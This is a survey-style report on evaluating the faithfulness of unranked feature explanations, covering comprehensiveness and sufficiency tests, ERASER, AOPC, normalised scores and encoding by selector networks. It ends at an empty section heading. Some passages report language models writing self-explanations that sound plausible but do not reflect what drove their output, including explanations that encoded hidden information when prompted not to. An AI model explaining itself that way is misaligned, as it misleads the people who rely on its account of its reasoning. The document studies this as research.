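# Measuring the faithfulness of explanations that select important features without ranking them

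## Selected sets, rankings and the two removal tests

A feature explanation accounts for a single output of a machine-learning model by pointing to parts of the input, called features. These may be the words of a film review, the sentences of a document or the entries on a loan application. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines feature explanations as those that identify the features with a key role in producing the output, "perhaps ordered or weighted somehow".

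A ranked explanation gives every feature a score, and sorting the scores gives an order of importance. An unranked explanation selects the important features without scoring or ordering them. Researchers who work with text usually call such a set a rationale or a highlight. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) has an example in which the paper's system selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from a review that was negative about a beer's looks. A reader can't tell from this list whether "pretty gross" counted for more than "cloudy". A ranking can be turned into a set by keeping its k highest-scored features, which is called top-k truncation, but the ranking can't be recovered from the set alone.

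Most explanations that people give each other are unranked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, describes selection as a separate mental process in which people pick a small subset of the causes they have identified to serve as the explanation. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) illustrates this with the advice to eat less beef for the sake of the climate. Most listeners will accept methane from cattle as the reason, although land use and deforestation matter too. A chatbot's "the main reasons were" follows the same custom, as does the list of "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give applicants they turn down. Highlighting also leaves phrases unranked, since each is either marked or unmarked. But naming one or two causes is enough only if the choice reflects how much the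 causes mattered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that names important features is faithful to the extent that those features mattered to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason for suspicion.

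Asking people what they think of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Even a measured benefit to users is little evidence of faithfulness. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model made its decisions.

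The gap matters a good deal for self-explanations, which a language model writes about its own output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current research on these models overemphasises plausibility, and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree. Because an explanation simplifies the model, some mismatch is certain, and a verdict of "unfaithful" is too easy to reach to be of much use.

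### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual proxies for selected sets take words away and record what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two standard ones their present form. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and S for the selected set. Then:

comprehensiveness of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

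sufficiency of S = f(x) − f(S alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the selected words lowered the model's confidence in its answer. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, since it measures how much confidence is lost when only the selected words are kept. A sufficiency of zero means that the selected words alone support the answer as strongly as the whole text did. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words made the model more confident.

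Both formulas use the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive, but after the removal it classifies the remaining text as negative with a probability of .90. The formula uses the .10 probability of "positive", not the .90 probability of "negative".

Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the output depends on S, and sufficiency tests the claim that S is enough to produce the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) observes that a rationale given without further comment can be read as either claim, and that nothing in the explanation specifies which one is meant. A poor score on one test therefore refutes only the reading which that test checks.

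Sufficiency alone is easy to satisfy with a selection that explains nothing, at least in systems where one network selects words and a second network learns to answer from them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes how training can produce a code in which the first network selects the first word of the text for one answer and the last word for the other. The second network then answers perfectly from a single word, while all the real evidence remains in the unselected text, where a test on that text will find it. This was the paper's main argument for also requiring comprehensiveness.

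Both tests share a weakness, because a review with words removed is often an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts the model was trained on. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, think a model is unlikely to process the remaining words the way it processed the full sentence, so a fall in the score may partly reflect damage to the sentence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same problem for the sufficiency test, which often has to discard most of the text. Sun still describes the two tests as the common way to assess highlights, but would treat them as specific diagnostics and read them alongside other properties of the explanation.

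### Four words

This example uses an invented model to keep the arithmetic simple. Its input has four words, A "superb", B "moving", C "drama" and D "today", and its output is the probability that a review is positive.

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | .50 |
| A | .85 |
| B | .80 |
| C | .60 |
| A, B | .92 |
| A, C | .88 |
| B, C | .84 |
| A, B, C | .95 |

Adding D changes nothing in any row, so these eight rows cover all sixteen possible selections, and the full review scores .95.

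Removing the set {A, B} leaves "drama today" and lowers the probability to .60, so comprehensiveness is .95 − .60 = .35. Keeping only {A, B} gives a probability of .92, so sufficiency is .95 − .92 = .03. Removing {A, C} leaves "moving today" and a probability of .80, so comprehensiveness is .15. Keeping only "superb" and "drama" gives .88, so sufficiency is .07.

{A, B} scores better than {A, C} on both tests, by .04 on sufficiency and .20 on comprehensiveness. Someone who saw only the sufficiency scores would call {A, C} a good explanation, nearly as good as {A, B}, but the comprehensiveness scores alone would make it seem weak.

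The reason is that "superb" and "moving" have much the same effect. "Superb" by itself raises the probability from .50 to .85, but deleting it from the full review lowers the probability by only .11, because "moving" is still there. {A, C} omits "moving", which hurts its result on only one of the two tests. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the two properties formally. A set is sufficient if keeping only that set brings the output within some tolerance of the original. It is necessary if removing it brings the output within that tolerance of the model's baseline, which is its average output when no features are given. With a tolerance of .10 and the output for no words as the baseline, {A, B} meets both conditions. {A, C} is sufficient but not necessary, since removing it leaves the probability at .80, well over .10 from the baseline of .50.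 The paper notes that this can happen whenever features outside the set are also important.

If each word contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, any set that did better on one test would also do better on the other. Removing S would lower the output by exactly what S adds by itself, so the two scores would always sum to f(x) minus the output for no words, which is .45 here. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind removal tests, without endorsing it. In the example, the scores sum to .38 for {A, B} and .22 for {A, C}. The shortfall from .45 measures how much the selected words overlap with the words left behind.

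The problem is worse when two features overlap completely. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which is about tracing causes inside neural networks, considers an effect with two causes that are each enough to produce it, so removing only one changes nothing. If "superb" and "moving" each guaranteed a prediction of .95 whatever else the review contained, "superb" would get a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, as if it were no more relevant than "today".

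When features interact, the two tests can rank two sets in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20 on the full input. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, and keeping only features 3 and 4 gives 6, so the first pair does better on sufficiency. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, and removing features 3 and 4 leaves 1, so the second pair does better on comprehensiveness. Both sets have two features, so length doesn't explain the disagreement, and neither test is faulty. Sufficiency depends on the score from the selected features alone, while comprehensiveness depends on the score from the remaining features alone, and in a model with interactions the first score doesn't determine the second.

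### One point on a curve, and the advantage of size

Two difficulties come up whenever someone tries to compare a selected set with a ranking, or with another set.

A ranking of the four words gives several sets to score: the top word, the top two and the top three. Each set has its own pair of scores, so the ranking produces a curve, which researchers often average into one number. The set {A, B} gives only one point, at two words. Comparing the ranking with this set requires choosing which part of the curve to use, and that choice can determine which of them scores better.

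Cutting the ranking to two words discards its order, which is the one thing a ranking has and a set lacks, so the choice may be less fair than it looks. Zhao and Aletras show this with two toy methods that both put "like" and "movie" on top but disagree about which comes first. The standard tests give the two methods identical scores. Zhao and Aletras and *Noiser* (2025) both count this as a defect, because the tests treat all selected words alike. This seems right as a criticism of how the tests handle rankings, but it doesn't apply to unranked explanations, which have no order to ignore. Zhao and Aletras propose blanking out part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to the word's importance score. An unranked set has no such scores, and assigning 1 to every selected word and 0 to the rest reduces the method to keeping or removing whole words again.

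The other difficulty is that a larger set tends to score better on both tests, because removing more words leaves less support for the answer and keeping more words leaves the input closer to the original. In the four-word model, no word counts against "positive", so adding a word to a set can't worsen either score. Selecting the entire review therefore gets the best possible scores, .45 and 0, but explains nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* prevents this by adding a compactness condition, which limits the number of selected words and the number of separate fragments, because otherwise the full text would trivially satisfy the sufficiency requirement.

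This tendency has exceptions. If the review also contained "overlong", and that word lowered the probability of "positive", adding it to a set would usually worsen both scores. In practice the tendency is strong. Zhao and Aletras measured it on film-review sentences, news items, biomedical abstracts and reading-comprehension passages, using rescaled versions of both scores for which higher is better. Both scores tended to rise as the selections grew, in a comparison that included randomly scored words. The effect was weaker for comprehensiveness on the biomedical abstracts. Zhao and Aletras suggest that a few words in these abstracts may contain all the relevant information, so removing more makes little difference.

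As selections got longer, the tests generally became less reliable at scoring a real method's choice of words above a random choice. On the reading-comprehension passages, selecting 30% of the words gave higher scores than selecting 20%, but the scores at 30% distinguished real methods from random choices less well. Zhao and Aletras conclude that a best length is hard to define and recommend scoring the whole ranking.

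An evaluator can't choose the size of a selected set, because the person or method that produced the set has already fixed it. An explanation that names five words therefore starts with an advantage over one that names two, regardless of which words they are.

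## ERASER: measures made for selected passages and extended to rankings

Researchers first defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency for unranked sets and later applied them to rankings. The idea behind comprehensiveness goes back to 2007, when Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko had annotators highlight the passages of a film review that justified its verdict. A classifier should be less sure of the verdict when those passages are deleted, leaving a "contrast example", than when it sees the full review. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used this requirement to train better classifiers.

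*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turned the deletion into a condition that a machine-selected set has to meet. Write X for the text, R for the selected words, Rᶜ for the remaining words and Y for the answer. The paper's two conditions are:

sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer still is, and h is a fixed margin. The second condition requires the remaining words to leave the answer clearly less certain than the selected words do. To enforce it, the paper trained another network, the complement predictor, to recover the answer from the remaining words alone.

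DeYoung and colleagues adopted both conditions for ERASER but replaced the additional network with the subtractions given earlier, which reuse the original model. This takes little compute and gives a score for a single explanation of a single text. However, a fixed model may not use evidence in the remaining words that a newly trained network would learn to use.

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the snippets that support the right answer. They include film reviews (Movies), factual claims with source texts (FEVER), reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (e-SNLI) and reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). Texts average 16 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

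### Two ways to turn a ranking into sets

Both ERASER formulas need a set, so DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways of converting a ranking.

The simpler conversion, top-k truncation, keeps the k_d highest-ranked tokens, where k_d is the average length of the human rationales in dataset d. In the film reviews used for training, people marked 9.35% of the text, or about 72 tokens in a review of average length. The top 72 tokens then form the set, and the two formulas apply unchanged.

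This makes a ranking roughly comparable to a human highlight, but it assumes that one length suits every text in the dataset and that the amount people mark is a reasonable guide to the amount the model uses. The second assumption is doubtful, because the amount people mark depends heavily on their instructions. The original film-review annotations didn't always cover all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark everything relevant. The marked share of the validation reviews was 7.45% in the original annotations and 19.10% in the exhaustive ones. For the clinical trials, it was 1.38% and 4.47%. Switching to the exhaustive annotations would more than double k_d without any change to the model or the ranking, and larger selections tend to score better.

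The other conversion is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues adapted it from work on image classifiers, in which researchers removed regions of a picture in order of importance and tracked the output. For comprehensiveness the formula is:

AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without r_k)], summed from k = 0 to |B|

B is the list of cut-offs, which are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and r_k is the set of tokens up to the k-th cut-off. For sufficiency, f(r_k alone) replaces f(x without r_k). For comprehensiveness, the difference at k = 0 is zero because no tokens have been removed, so the printed formula divides the sum of the other five differences by six. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) divides by five, which makes the same comprehensiveness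 a fifth larger. Comparing AOPC scores across papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

AOPC doesn't depend on human annotations, and it partly uses the order of the tokens. A token in the top 1% is removed at all five cut-offs, while a token ranked 30% of the way down is removed only at the last. Swapping two tokens that lie between the same two cut-offs doesn't change the score.

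AOPC also gives the five sizes equal weight, regardless of how many words matter in a given text. In a clinical-trial report of average length, the smallest cut removes about 48 tokens and the largest about 2,380, although the human rationales cover little more than 1% of the text. In a 16-token sentence pair, the 1% and 5% cuts are each less than one token.

A selected set has only one size, so it has no AOPC, and its single score isn't comparable with an average over five other sizes. Cutting the rankings at k_d would have allowed a closer comparison, but ERASER reports only AOPC scores for rankings.

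### The scores for rankings

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking tokens for the same model. One used attention, the weights the network uses to combine information from different tokens. Another was LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. As a baseline, they also gave tokens random scores and averaged the results over ten runs. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

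| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | .129 / .097 | .187 / .093 | .058 / .330 |
| FEVER | .037 / .122 | .212 / .014 | .034 / .122 |
| MultiRC | .036 / .052 | .213 / −.079 | .029 / .081 |
| e-SNLI | .105 / .583 | .437 / .389 | .081 / .487 |

The random column is a useful baseline because it uses the same cut-offs, and so the same set sizes, as the other two. Removing random tokens from the film reviews lowers the model's confidence by .058 on average, so LIME's ranking accounts for only .129 of the .187 drop when its top tokens are removed. The difference in sufficiency is larger. Keeping only LIME's top tokens lowers confidence by .093, compared with .330 for the same number of random tokens.

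On FEVER, attention and random tokens have the same sufficiency, .122, which might look respectable without the random scores for comparison. On e-SNLI, attention scores better than random tokens on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. LIME's negative sufficiency on MultiRC means the model was on average more confident when it saw only the top-ranked tokens.

LIME has the best scores in all four rows, but it has an advantage because it estimates feature importance by altering the input and recording the output, which is very close to what the two tests do. Attention weights come from inside the network and have no such connection to the tests.

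### Whether the measures prefer real explanations to random ones

Chan and colleagues turned the comparison with random scores into a test of the measures themselves. They define the diagnosticity of a measure F as the probability that F prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u really is more faithful:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues built pairs in which one explanation, u, seemed very likely to be more faithful than the other, v. They took u from an established method such as LIME and made v by giving every token a random score. They prove that if u is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε, the resulting estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

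They generated 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two kinds of classifier. With BERT, a widely used language model, the real method scored better on comprehensiveness in 76.7% of pairs on average and on sufficiency in 73.6%. With a simpler convolutional network, the figures were 75.5% and 75.1%. These were the two highest averages among the six measures for both classifiers. On a measure based only on whether deleting the top token changes the answer, the real method scored better in just 8.1% of pairs with BERT, mostly because the answer usually stays the same and the two explanations tie. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency took five runs of the model per explanation, while two other measures that process one token at a time took 87 on average.

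Chan and colleagues recommend both measures on this basis. Both do better than the other four, but a measure that gives the random ranking the better score about a quarter of the time is a weak guide to any single explanation. It is more useful for comparing averages over many texts.

The absolute percentages depend on ε being small. Chan and colleagues argue that it is, because real methods, unlike random scores, draw on the model's behaviour. But some of the methods they test use gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that many gradient-based methods are often no better than random scores. If so, some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Other methods in the test, including LIME, work by altering the input, so removal measures may favour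 them whether or not they are faithful.

Zhao and Aletras got much lower figures when they repeated the test with rescaled versions of the two measures. Averaged over the cut-offs, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of .394 and sufficiency .349. Values below one half could mean that the random ranking usually scored better or that many pairs tied. Zhao and Aletras's own versions of the measures, which use the importance scores directly, reached .529 and .462. Diagnosticity evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the test to explanations in ordinary language and edits the model to construct the faithful and unfaithful explanations.

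Chan and colleagues' figures are all for rankings scored by AOPC. They don't show how often a single score for a single selected set would favour the right set.

### Why ERASER did not test hard selectors

ERASER does include sets, in a separate table. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish soft selection, which gives every token a score, from hard selection, in which one network selects passages and a second answers using only those passages. Names for the two networks vary between papers, and this report calls the first the selector and the second the predictor.

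The best-known design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained both networks together, without any human highlights, to minimise

(error of the predictor on the selected words) + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps selections short and the third encourages the selection of whole phrases. On reviews that rated several aspects of a beer, the selector chose about 14% of the words for "appearance", and 96.3% of those words were in sentences that annotators had labelled as describing appearance.

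DeYoung and colleagues call hard selectors "inherently faithful" because their design shows which passages the predictor used, so they reported only how well the selections agreed with human highlights. This is partly justified. The system's answer to the full text is the predictor's answer to the selected words, so f(x) equals f(S alone) and sufficiency is zero whatever S contains. But the design doesn't guarantee high comprehensiveness, because the selector can leave out equally good evidence.

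ERASER therefore never scores sets and rankings on the same scale. It gives removal scores for rankings but not for hard selectors, and agreement with people is a poor substitute. On the film reviews, for example, attention ranked the human-marked tokens higher than LIME did (.417 against .280 on the benchmark's measure of agreement), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness.

According to a footnote, calling these systems faithful assumes that their networks are "independent". ERASER's version of the Lei design gave the selector and predictor separate weights but trained them together. Only the pipeline systems also kept training separate, with the selector trained first and the predictor afterwards.

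In the same table, the version of the Lei design that learned without human highlights had no measurable overlap with the human rationales on MultiRC. Its answers still scored .648, almost the same as the .655 of the version that learned from highlights and overlapped substantially. The table marks this as a case where rationale training had degenerated. The result should have prompted a closer look, because agreement scores can't show what the system was relying on instead.

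The assumption still appears in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), which describes the two-network design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

### How a selection can carry the answer

The selector reads the whole text before choosing any words, so it can predict the answer and encode it in its choice of words, as in the code of first and last words described earlier. Joint training rewards this because the predictor learns whatever code the selector uses.

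Jethani and colleagues show that such a code can work with a single pixel. They trained L2X, a method of this type, to recognise handwritten digits while showing the predictor only one pixel of each image. It was right 96.0% of the time, against 97.8% for a network that saw the entire image. The pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, but an image has 784 pixel positions, so a different position can stand for each digit. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best solution to the training objective never selects more than one feature if the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and the objective penalises larger selections.

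To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a new predictor on inputs with each feature kept or removed by a coin flip. The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the new predictor has no code to learn and must use the values of the features it sees. It is then tested on the feature sets that the selector chose. L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance level. For INVASE, another jointly trained method, it fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

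They also built a selector, REAL-X, that trains against a predictor of this kind from the start. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and still 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first. Their ranking is evidence of plausibility, but the accuracy under EVAL-X is the better reason to think that the selected pixels contain real evidence.

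*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* found similar behaviour in text. One of its systems predicted the answer first and then selected about eight words from a short beer review. The predictor reached 87.0% accuracy from those words, compared with 87.1% from the full text. But a separate network reached 85.8% from the words left behind, compared with only 83.1% when random words were removed instead. The selection was sufficient for its own predictor but removed less evidence than a random selection would have. When the selector was also trained to lower the separate network's accuracy, accuracy from the remaining words fell to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words fell only slightly, to 85.3%.

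Whether the original claim of faithfulness holds depends on what counts as the model. The digit predictor used only one pixel, so the explanation is faithful to the predictor. But the system that a user meets also includes the selector, which looked at the whole image. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) likewise says that degenerate models in effect base their decisions on the entire document. Someone who asks why the system read a digit as a 7 wants to know about the whole system, so the single pixel is a bad explanation for them.

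A jointly trained selector doesn't necessarily use a code. Lei and colleagues predicted graded ratings from beer reviews, and their selections were mostly about the right aspect. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that such ratings give the selector more feedback than a yes-or-no answer and make a code less likely. It reduced the ratings to two classes and found that the same design then tended to select colour words such as "yellow", which it takes as a sign of a code.

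Newer systems still have this problem. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* observed degeneration in most cases, usually through the position of the selected sentence. It addressed this by comparing the selections' positions in the document across classes and discarding model versions in which they differed too much.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) investigated how a code between the selector and predictor might begin. They had a selector pick 10% of each beer review at random and trained a predictor on these fragments, where it reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor's high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which points to memorisation. Liu and colleagues argue that such a predictor gives the selector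 misleading feedback, and that further training can then strengthen the accidental pattern. They add an "attacker" that searches the same text for words that would push the predictor towards the wrong answer, and the predictor learns to treat those words as uninformative.

### Codes that pass the comprehensiveness test

Training against a complement predictor works when a code leaves the real evidence in the remaining words. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows that some codes don't leave it there. The paper says an explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected still helps to predict the answer once their values are known. In one of the paper's examples, a method for diagnosing pneumonia selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't, so the choice of feature helps to predict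 the diagnosis even though the feature's value doesn't.

A subtler example uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each showing 0 or 1. When *c* is 1, the answer matches *a* 90% of the time. When *c* is 0, it matches *b* 90% of the time. The explanation includes *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never includes *c*.

Suppose a and c are both 1, so the explanation selects a. The full input gives the answer 1 a probability of .90. Without a, the probability is .50, because b is irrelevant when c is 1. Comprehensiveness is therefore .40, the maximum here. For a jointly trained predictor that receives a, the selection itself reveals that c is 1, so the predictor also gives .90, and sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. But someone who knows only that a is 1, and not why the explanation selected it, should assign .70, halfway between .90 and .50. Measured that way, sufficiency is .20,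 which is the contribution of c.

Jethani and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that includes only the image omits the reason it was relevant. In their simulations, REAL-X always selected the feature corresponding to troponin, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

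Puli and colleagues use the coin example to compare evaluation methods. ROAR and FRESH, two existing methods that score a set by how poorly the remaining features predict the answer, both give the coin explanation their best possible score. EVAL-X does better, because it never gives an encoding explanation its best score. But if an explanation may name only one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above one that always names c. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, penalises the information that the selection adds, and they prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

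That standard is strict. Always naming c doesn't encode, but c alone doesn't help predict the answer, whereas naming a or b at least identifies the coin that mattered. EVAL-X's scoring seems defensible for someone who wants a short and mostly right explanation. STRIPE-X suits someone who needs to be sure that an explanation contains no hidden information.

Encoding can occur even when no second network has learned to read the explainer's selections. Given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer can identify "not great" as the verdict on the film and then name "terrible", which is more strongly negative but describes the day. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024) reports, in the abstract of its published version, that a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment encoded even when it was prompted to avoid this.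 A self-explanation that names a few words can therefore have the same fault as a jointly trained selector.

Nguyen's later work, *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (2026), extends sufficiency to explanations of any form and proves that sufficiency can change with the assumed distribution of inputs. In the coin example, if c came up 1 in nine cases out of ten, knowing that a is 1 would justify a probability of .86 instead of .70, and the loss would shrink from .20 to .04. Omitting c would then hardly matter, although the explanation would name the same coin and the same rule would produce the answer.

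## Human highlights and scores rescaled to the model

ERASER uses human highlights, which are entirely unranked, as a standard for machine explanations to match. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied the two removal tests to human highlights and found that the highlights often score poorly.

The annotators were explaining why an answer is correct, not why a model gave it. A low score may therefore mean that they left out evidence the task requires, or that the model relies on something else. Agreement with human highlights is better suited to measuring plausibility, which is how *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses it.

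Four of the six datasets (the film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI) came from ERASER. The fifth, WikiAttack, has 1,049 Wikipedia comments in which people marked every personal attack. The sixth, SST, consists of one-sentence film reviews. Its annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase, and from these ratings Carton and colleagues highlighted the phrases whose sentiment was stronger than that of any of their parts. The highlights covered 11.3% of the average film review and 34.6% of the average SST sentence.

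Carton and colleagues scored the highlights with logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older neural network that reads words in sequence) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that was the most accurate of the four. For sufficiency, they subtracted the loss of confidence from 1 so that higher is better on both tests. They counted any gain in confidence as no change.

Comprehensiveness ranged from about .3 to .5 across the datasets with RoBERTa and was far lower with the classical models. Sufficiency was also lower with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets, so the same highlights looked better or worse depending on the model and the test. Scores kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so even two saved versions of one model can give the same highlight different scores.

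Individual examples show that a human highlight can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult alone fully supported the model's answer (sufficiency 1.0), but deleting it changed almost nothing (comprehensiveness .001) because the other insult remained. An e-SNLI example pairs a man who "sits" on a couch with a man who is "laying" on it, and the annotator marked those two verbs as the contradiction. Deleting them removed nearly all of the model's confidence in its answer (comprehensiveness .999), but the verbs alone gave it almost no support (sufficiency .002). A person can see the contradiction from the two verbs, but the model evidently also needed the sentences around them.

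A low sufficiency score doesn't always mean that evidence is missing. On MultiRC, the highlights had a sufficiency of .85, yet RoBERTa answered more accurately from the highlights than from the full text. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell when RoBERTa saw only the highlights, but a new RoBERTa trained on highlights did significantly better. At least part of the drop in accuracy came from giving the original model fragments, which it had not been trained on.

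### The null difference

Annotators usually marked nothing in harmless Wikipedia comments, since these contain no attacks. Oddly, these empty or nearly empty highlights had higher sufficiency than the highlights of real attacks, because the model had learned to answer "no attack" by default. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one", the empty highlight had a sufficiency of .971, because the model was almost as sure of its answer with no words as with all of them.

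Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is how much confidence the model loses when the entire text disappears:

N = f(x) − f(no words)

On their reversed scale, the sufficiency of a set S is 1 − [f(x) − f(S alone)], and the sufficiency of an empty set is 1 − N. They subtract the second from the first, so that an empty set scores 0, and divide by N, so that a set that preserves all the model's confidence scores 1. For comprehensiveness, they divide by the value for the whole text, which is also N. When no score needs clipping, the formulas simplify to:

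normalised sufficiency of S = [f(S alone) − f(no words)] / N

normalised comprehensiveness of S = [f(x) − f(x without S)] / N

Higher is now better for both. Any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end.

In the four-word review, the full text scores .95 and the empty text scores .50, so N is .45. For {A, B}, "superb" and "moving", normalised sufficiency is (.92 − .50)/.45 = .93, and normalised comprehensiveness is (.95 − .60)/.45 = .78. For {A, C}, "superb" and "drama", normalised sufficiency is .84 and normalised comprehensiveness is .33.

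The gap between the two scores again reflects the overlap between the selected words and the remaining words. A gap in the other direction, as with "sits" and "laying", means that the selected words support the model's prediction only in combination with the rest.

### What the rescaling corrects

For the harmless comment, N is only .029, and the empty highlight's sufficiency drops from .971 to 0. Across WikiAttack, normalisation showed that highlights for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty input. On FEVER, it removed most of the wide difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the difference came from the model's default answer. On the film reviews and MultiRC, the differences between classes remained, so a default answer can't explain them.

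Normalisation also removed most of the apparent advantage of weaker models on sufficiency. Logistic regression on SST was an exception and scored very high on both tests. It was rarely confident, and often gave its answer a probability between .5 and .7, so N was small and small changes in probability were large fractions of it. If the full text scores .60 and the empty text .50, a fall of .05 gives a normalised comprehensiveness of .50. The same fall in the four-word review gives .11. If the empty text scores as high as the full text, N is zero and the formulas are undefined.

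For a single input and model, dividing by N can't reverse the order of two sets, since both have the same N. The division matters when someone averages scores over many inputs or compares models. The result then depends on what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete the words. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), which applies the formulas to machine-selected sets, replaces the input with zeros. A model may have different default answers for these two empty inputs, so normalised scores from different papers aren't necessarily comparable.

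### Size remains uncorrected

The null difference doesn't depend on the set, so it can't compensate for the set's size. In the four-word review, {A} scores .78 and .24, {A, B} scores .93 and .78, and {A, B, C} scores a perfect 1 on both. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that a highlight can be full of irrelevant words and still score well on both tests.

Their remedy is to delete words from the highlight at random, in steps of 5%, and plot how the average normalised scores decline. This produces a curve for an unranked set without imposing an order on its words. If sufficiency falls slowly, the highlight contains unnecessary words. These may be irrelevant, in which case comprehensiveness should fall slowly too. They may instead duplicate each other, in which case comprehensiveness should fall fast, because each word removed from the highlight joins the rest of the text, where it can still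 support the answer.

Dropping one word at random from {A, B} lowers average sufficiency from .93 to .72 but average comprehensiveness from .78 to .20. This pattern indicates duplication, which is correct here because "superb" and "moving" express much the same opinion. Carton and colleagues found the same pattern in the film reviews, SST, and WikiAttack. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the highlighted words depend on each other. This is expected for MultiRC at least, since it was built so that each answer requires several sentences.

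The curves help diagnose a padded highlight, but they don't produce a score that compares short and long sets fairly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a related problem for methods that score every word. Their scores can remove different amounts of information from the input, so the paper normalises for the expected loss.

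### Normalized AOPC

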